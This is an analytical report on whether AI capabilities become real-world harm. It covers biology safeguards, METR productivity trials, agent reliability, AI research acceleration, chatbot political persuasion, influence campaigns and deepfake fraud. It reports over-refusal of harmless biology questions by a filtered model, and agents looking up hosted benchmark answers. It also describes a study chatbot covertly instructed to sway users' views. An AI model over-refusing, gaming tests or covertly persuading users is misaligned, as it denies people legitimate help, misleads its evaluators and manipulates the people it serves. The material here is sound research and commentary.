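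The uncertainty has moved to a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a *novel* weapon. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty," and Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold either. The company now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

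Anthropic nevertheless rates the overall risk from known weapons as low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August after finding the eleven-month gap in its filters, but kept the rating at "low." So Anthropic agrees with the optimists that a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily mean a high risk.

OpenAI's biology rating for GPT-6 Astra is still precautionary, but the company has confirmed the model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI first strengthened its internal controls when it determined that Astra *might* reach "Critical," a level of cyber capability it had never assigned to a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that by the September release the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level. Pessimists can fairly cite this as a case where waiting for certainty would have meant acting late,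 although OpenAI confirmed a capability, not an attack.

### Could the argument justify anything?

Optimists object that nobody can refute the claim "we cannot rule it out." No experiment can prove that a model will never help a terrorist, just as none could prove it of a search engine or a university library. If failure to prove safety is enough to justify a restriction, it could justify any restriction, and restrictions have already hindered the researchers whose harmless biology questions Fable 5 blocked. Mowshowitz, who is not an optimist but agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not have triggered CB-2, also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher result would have triggered it.

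Pessimists answer that companies have ruled the risk out when the evidence allowed it. Anthropic did so for Sonnet 3.7, and again for Claude Sonnet 4 even while applying stronger protections to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 but did not come near the threshold. So when a company says it cannot rule out the risk, it means that a test that could have given reassurance did not. The measures were also narrow and reversible. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, and the 85% cut to Fable 5's blocks shows that it will loosen a safeguard whose drawbacks are too great.

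This is a good answer for 2025, but it gets weaker as models improve. Once every new flagship model passes a test, the test can no longer reassure anyone, and "cannot rule out" becomes automatic. The promise to remove protections also needs a stated result that would lead to their removal. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. That makes it more important to define what would put a model below those thresholds.

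Even without such a result, filtering a narrow set of biology questions can be a reasonable precaution. A ban on downloadable models would be far more restrictive, and being unable to rule out a risk doesn't show whether it is large enough to justify a ban. To support a restriction that large, pessimists need an estimate of how much harm it would prevent.

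## Do test scores predict useful work?

Biological attacks are too rare to show how often a dangerous skill turns into harm. Useful work is easier to study, because many people use AI in their jobs and researchers can time them. Models do superbly on programming tests, yet economies have changed slowly, so optimists argue that a model that does superbly on a virology test may not change much either. This analogy holds only if test scores overstate usefulness and attackers face the same obstacles as employers. Scores clearly overstated usefulness in early 2025, and they probably still do in many workplaces. Whether attackers face the same obstacles depends on the attack.

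### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known evidence of a gap is a randomised controlled trial from METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It studied 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

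The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw difference was 34%, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder, and the estimate corrects for that.)

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. The mistake also lost them time, because AI was optional on the jobs where it was allowed, and they could have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down.

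This is strong evidence against trusting people's reports of their own productivity. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because these people knew their code very well and needed little help. On more self-contained work, AI was already saving time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a complex task the company chose, though with a wide confidence interval.

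METR had trouble repeating its experiment. It began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The original ten were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newcomers 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so both are null results.

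METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because people had started refusing to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial at all. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back jobs to avoid having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some people off. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

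So the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that would probably drive away even more AI enthusiasts. People's reluctance to give AI up is some evidence that it had become useful, but the 2025 group was just as convinced that it was, which weakens that evidence.

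### Why a high score may save no time

Part of the explanation is that programming benchmarks usually grade a model's code with automatic tests, while the people who run a large project want more than working code. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a job right on these projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A human reviewer would send that code back even if it passed the automatic tests.

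The models also lacked context. Programmers said AI missed unwritten details of their projects, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A benchmark question usually has to contain everything needed to answer it, so it can't test how a model handles missing context.

Then somebody has to check the work. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and trying AI first uses up 25 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, and the programmer does the job by hand whenever it fails, the expected time in minutes is

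$$25 + 60(1-p).$$

At a 30% success rate, the job takes 67 minutes on average, 12% longer than without AI. At 80%, it takes 37 minutes. Using AI saves time only when the success rate is above about 42%. In this example, a model could improve from 0% to 40% without saving any time, and the next improvement would start to save some. A long period without productivity gains is therefore poor evidence that the next model won't bring any.

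### Reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the broad case that capability is not impact, have since tried to measure one of the obstacles, unreliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved actions such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose, and asked the agents how confident they were.

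The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency (behaving the same way each time), robustness (coping with faults and rewording) and predictability (having confidence that matches results). Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency, one part of the consistency score, shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. If one solves the same 80% of tasks every time, its outcome consistency is 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is only 0.36, and its owner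 can't predict which runs will fail.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the least accurate model to 80.0% for the most accurate, while their overall reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85. Most of the difference in reliability came from predictability, which was 0.43 for the least accurate model and 0.81 for the most accurate. The most accurate model was nearly five times as accurate as the least accurate one but only slightly more consistent, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.72.

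These figures replace bleaker ones. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other. Those ratios come from a preprint that mistakenly gave a consistency of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The team has corrected the mistake and still finds only small gains in reliability. While fixing the tests, the team also caught agents going straight to websites that hosted the answers, which can also make benchmark scores overstate what a model can do.

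Whether the gains are small depends partly on the scale. An increase from 0.69 to 0.85 cuts the shortfall from perfect reliability by about half. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years. They don't think progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think reliability will keep mattering for autonomous work in high-stakes settings until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a good assistant if somebody checks its work. The preprint was finished too early to cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

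### The wider economy

The early data on jobs fit the optimists' view well. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to draft text and answer questions, and no agent could do a day's work on its own.

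The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. With growth at that rate, it seems unlikely that AI has already transformed most work. AI could still be having a moderate effect, since productivity also changes for many other reasons. A national average would also hide a very large effect in a few small workplaces.

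### Research at the AI companies

Anthropic may be one such workplace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

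Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analysing the index give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. One possible reason for the 1.4 figure is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean some of the company's apparent acceleration is not real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

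In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This better kind of model could have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI's help contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

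Still, METR found in 2025 that AI slowed programmers down, and its team had not expected much acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That makes the finding of acceleration harder to dismiss as hype.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, she estimates that methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. Her simple model weights these equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$.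 With $C$ unchanged, doubling the rate requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. She then raises the figure because good ideas get harder to find, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of ten times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to support her, but METR's 2025 trial gave people reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. That is a big assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. People may also use AI for extra jobs that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, so a METR survey (2026)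 asked separately about the speed of work and its value.

Optimists can also use Cotra's model. If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, then computing power is limiting progress, as the optimists' argument about bottlenecks predicts.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Either the October report went out of date very quickly or the two statements are about different things.

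The Anthropic finding is the best evidence so far that high scores can turn into valuable work, but the setting was unusually favourable. The staff are expert users with access to unreleased models, and many of their experiments give quick, clear results. Their output is also measured largely in benchmark scores, so the finding doesn't show that the better models are proportionally more useful to anyone else. Faster research also isn't the same as harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

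### Are attackers like employers?

Some obstacles that hold back employers don't matter to criminals. Missing documentation and untidy style can make code unacceptable to a large software project, but a thief needs code to work only once. Missing context could be a bigger problem for criminals, though, because an outsider attacking a company usually knows less about its systems than its own programmers do.

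The analogy holds best for harms that need long, coordinated work. Suppose an operation has 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. If a single mistake ruins the whole operation, it succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the attacker can notice each failed step and repeat it once, the chance rises to about 95%. Unreliability therefore gives substantial protection only when failed steps are hard to notice, hard to repeat or likely to alert somebody.

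When the whole attack is cheap to repeat, the analogy fails. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time is useless to almost any employer, who would have to find and fix the other 95% of its work. An attacker can ignore the failures. In 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Researchers measure an agent's success over repeated tries in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. For an agent with an 80% chance on each of five independent tries, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. A company that wants a dependable customer-service agent needs a high pass^k, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only a high pass@k. We can therefore learn a lot from the gap between accuracy and reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured about when companies will trust agents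 to work alone, but much less about when criminals will find them worth using.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the tries being independent. A 5% success rate could instead mean that the agent always defeats one target in 20 and never defeats the rest. Twenty tries against the same target would then still have only a 5% chance of success. But an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can try 20 different targets once each, which brings the chance back to 64%. Thieves can often do this, but a spy who wants one particular company's secrets can't.

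A failed try can also get the attacker caught. If each failure has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance of succeeding within 20 tries falls from 64% to about 33%, even though the AI hasn't changed.

The attacker must also be able to tell whether an attempt worked. That is easy when money arrives in an account or a stolen password works. Someone trying to grow a virus may spend weeks and scarce materials on one attempt and still not know. That is closer to the situation of METR's programmers, who had to check everything the AI gave them. Slow productivity growth is therefore a fair reason to lower an estimate of biological risk somewhat, at least for attackers without the training to check their own results, but not a good reason to expect little fraud.

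## Does persuasion in experiments become political influence?

In experiments, where researchers can measure persuasion precisely, AI now beats expert human persuaders. Outside experiments, someone trying to sway an election may never learn whether a message changed any votes, and researchers have the same difficulty. They mostly rely on reports of influence campaigns that AI companies caught, and on election results that had many other causes. That evidence suggests that AI's political influence is so far much smaller than the experiments alone would imply, though probably not zero.

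### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much conversations with 19 language models changed the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. They estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

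An effect of 9.4 points is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a lot, and someone who goes from 20 to 35 still disagrees. The number who would vote differently depends on how many started near the middle.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to use information and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point. But in the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

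Persuasive AI also doesn't require a leading model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive. When they used it to choose a small downloadable model's replies, the small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ skilled human persuaders, so the effect of AI in a campaign depends partly on whether it is more persuasive than they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models beat standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at arguing, using 18,978 text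 conversations with 6,923 participants. The participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

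The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Some then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

AI had the advantage because it wrote faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The tie isn't very reassuring, because nobody has to impose those limits outside a laboratory.

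In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. This shows that AI's advantage isn't confined to answers on a rating scale, although Narayanan and Kapoor have discounted a similar donation experiment.

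When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months, but the later study still found about a seventh. This suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

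All these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation for money, whereas voters have no obligation to take part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls the participants' situation "enforced exposure" and observes that most research on AI persuasion relies on it.

### Influence campaigns from 2024 to the 2026 midterms

Many experts expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). They warned of a flood of *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, audio or video). In May 2024, OpenAI began reporting on covert groups that used its models to produce propaganda. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said AI helped these groups write more and translate better, but didn't help them get anyone to read the result. In an interview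 carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said, "If you don't have the distribution systems, you're going to struggle getting it across."

Two years later, OpenAI was still catching campaigns with the same problem. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, Category One. The rating is based on how many platforms a campaign uses and whether it reaches real people outside its own network of accounts.

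A Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) did somewhat better. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. The campaign's social media posts typically had few views, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three, meaning that it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching a real audience.

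In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had gotten around the distribution problem by inventing seven journalists and placing almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Real news outlets already have readers and some of their trust. But the number of published stories doesn't measure how many people read them, let alone how many changed their minds.

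The November 2026 midterms were the first American elections with heavy spending on AI advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That puts 2024 spending at no more than about $62,000, so the 2024 election provided little evidence about the effects of AI ads.

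The 2026 ads seem to have made little difference either. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of them, yet the party suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). The deepfakes didn't defeat him, but they may still have reduced his vote. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust, which election results don't measure.

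### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on the gap between experiments and ordinary life, because it measured persuasion in both settings among the same people. The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

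For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

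Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so on its own it is compatible with no effect, but the more sensitive attitude scale showed a small, statistically significant effect.

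The 21 points look far larger than the results of the earlier experiments mostly because they are in a different unit. The same conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. A moderate change in the average rating can produce a large change in a yes-or-no vote when many people start near the dividing line.

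The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income and raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group had still heard nothing about basic income by the end.

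Optimists can fairly take this as support for their view that exposure is the bottleneck. But failing to reach people explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07.$$

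This is still only about a fifth of 0.36, so lack of reach accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap and leaves a factor of five to explain. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were so short. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of many covert arguments had had weeks to fade. Hearing more covert arguments didn't seem to increase their effect. Participants whose earlier chats had suggested the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

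Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. A company whose chatbot argued harder might change more minds, but it would also be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

### What stands between a conversation and a vote

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Participants in experiments always receive the message, but in ordinary life most people don't use chatbots for politics. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used one for information about the 2026 election (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Those who ask about politics mostly want facts, such as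 the date of the vote. Politics made up about half a percent of Americans' conversations with Claude, roughly the same as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice (freesystems, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*).

Acceptance depends partly on trust. Telling people that a machine wrote a message may not protect them much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An unknown social media account has more trouble gaining trust, which is why the Iranian operatives wanted real newspapers. Chatbots can provide similar credibility. A fake video that accused Talarico of misconduct appeared the day after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'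 *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who doubted the video and looked it up could have ended up believing it.

In an election, voters also hear from the other side. Two campaigns with equally persuasive AI would partly cancel each other out, and any advantage would go to the campaign with better access to voters or to the best models. Cancellation can't explain the midterms, though, because one party's supporters produced nearly all the AI ads. A better explanation is that the ads were one-way messages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word written messages.

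Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average effect on policy issues in the British study, and many of those voters would have needed to move much further before changing their vote. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the most fixed.

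The effect also has to last until election day. A conversation in the spring will have lost most of its effect by then, but one in the final week will have lost little. This fading protects elections more than it protects scam victims, because someone who gets a phone call in a cloned voice may send the money within minutes.

### Can a small shift decide an election?

Pessimists accept that most influence campaigns have failed, but they don't think limited exposure will remain the obstacle. More than a billion people already use AI, so whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. The study by Velez and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of this argument. The researchers controlled the chatbot and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but still reached only 60% of them, mostly with passing remarks.

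However, their instructions were deliberately restrained, and they did not train the model to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do. Political use may also grow. In states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20%. Campaigns and covert groups also reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These conversations are closer to the open persuasion that worked well in experiments, because the sender can bring up politics first.

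Even a small effect can matter if the vote is close. Suppose AI reaches 10% of voters, and 1 in 100 of those switches sides, all in the same direction. Then 0.1% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by twice as much:

$$2 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.002,$$

or 0.2 percentage points. With five million voters, that is 10,000 votes. It would change the winner only if the margin was below 0.2 points and the losing side was the one AI had helped.

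A popular chatbot could plausibly reach 10% of voters, given that 8% already ask chatbots about the election. A switching rate of 1 in 100 is close to the estimate for covert persuasion about basic income. But Velez and colleagues chose that issue partly because few people have firm views on it, so the rate is probably too high for a choice between well-known candidates. The 10% figure is far too high for the foreign campaigns that OpenAI caught. If a Telegram channel had 20,000 followers, all voters in one state, and 1 in 100 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 400 votes.

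Nobody could detect a shift of 0.2 points in the results. In a close two-way race, the standard error of the margin in a poll of $n$ people is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so getting it down to 0.1 points would take about a million respondents. Commentators who say that AI didn't sway the midterms can rule out a large effect, but not one of this size.

The known campaigns also exclude any that went undetected. OpenAI found the Russian operation it reported in October partly because the operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Those updates contained information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. A group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record with an AI company, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for these operations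 emphasises Chinese models of this kind. Detection may also have got worse. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms.

This is a good reason not to treat company reports as a full count, but a weaker reason to suspect that a hidden campaign has had a large effect. A campaign that influences millions of people has to show them its messages, and journalists and researchers can see those messages too, even if they don't know who is responsible. Private conversations are harder to observe. Outsiders can ask a public chatbot the same political questions every week and check whether its answers start to favor one side, but they can't test a text exchange between a campaign's AI and one voter this way.

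## Voice-clone and deepfake fraud: where capability did become harm

Fraud is easier to count than political influence, because victims usually find out that their money is gone. It is also the pessimists' clearest example of AI capability causing harm. Criminals have used AI to copy real people's voices and faces and stolen tens of millions of dollars at a time. It is much less clear how much they would have stolen without AI.

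### How the scam works

Most of these scams are older than the technology. A caller pretends to be a grandchild who needs bail money tonight, or a chief executive who needs the finance department to send a payment for a secret acquisition. The urgency gives the victim no time to think, and the secrecy discourages them from asking anyone. AI adds a voice or a face that the victim recognises. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that criminals can find recordings of a prominent person in interviews, conference talks and company videos, and use software to make that voice say anything. The caller doesn't have to be good at arguing, because the victim would willingly help the real grandchild or obey the real chief executive.

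The best protection is for the victim to hang up and call the real person on a number the victim already had, which works no matter how good the imitation is.

The standard example is from 2024, when an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, sent criminals about $25 million. (Il Post tells the story without naming Arup and calls the company a financial institution.) The employee first received a message about a confidential transaction and found it suspicious, but was then invited to a video conference where a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed the request. AI probably made the difference in this case, since the employee sent the money only after the video call.

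### The Fideuram theft

In February 2026 criminals took €95 million from Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then got a confirming phone call, apparently from a senior partner at a prominent law firm. The sources say the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, and Il Post adds that Molesini knew the lawyer personally.

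*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which cites a Milan court's seizure order, reports that the criminals prepared much more than a voice. They sent Molesini a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. They also wrote to Fideuram's head of finance, posing as the company's chief executive, and told him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini, which later came. The first message to Molesini came from a number he didn't know, but he trusted its familiar tone.

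The money left in eleven transfers over three days. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of it warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and the Portuguese bank blocked another €13.1 million. That would leave about €39.5 million missing, though Reuters puts the figure at €36 million. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two more such thefts from Italian banks, of €24 million and €2 million.

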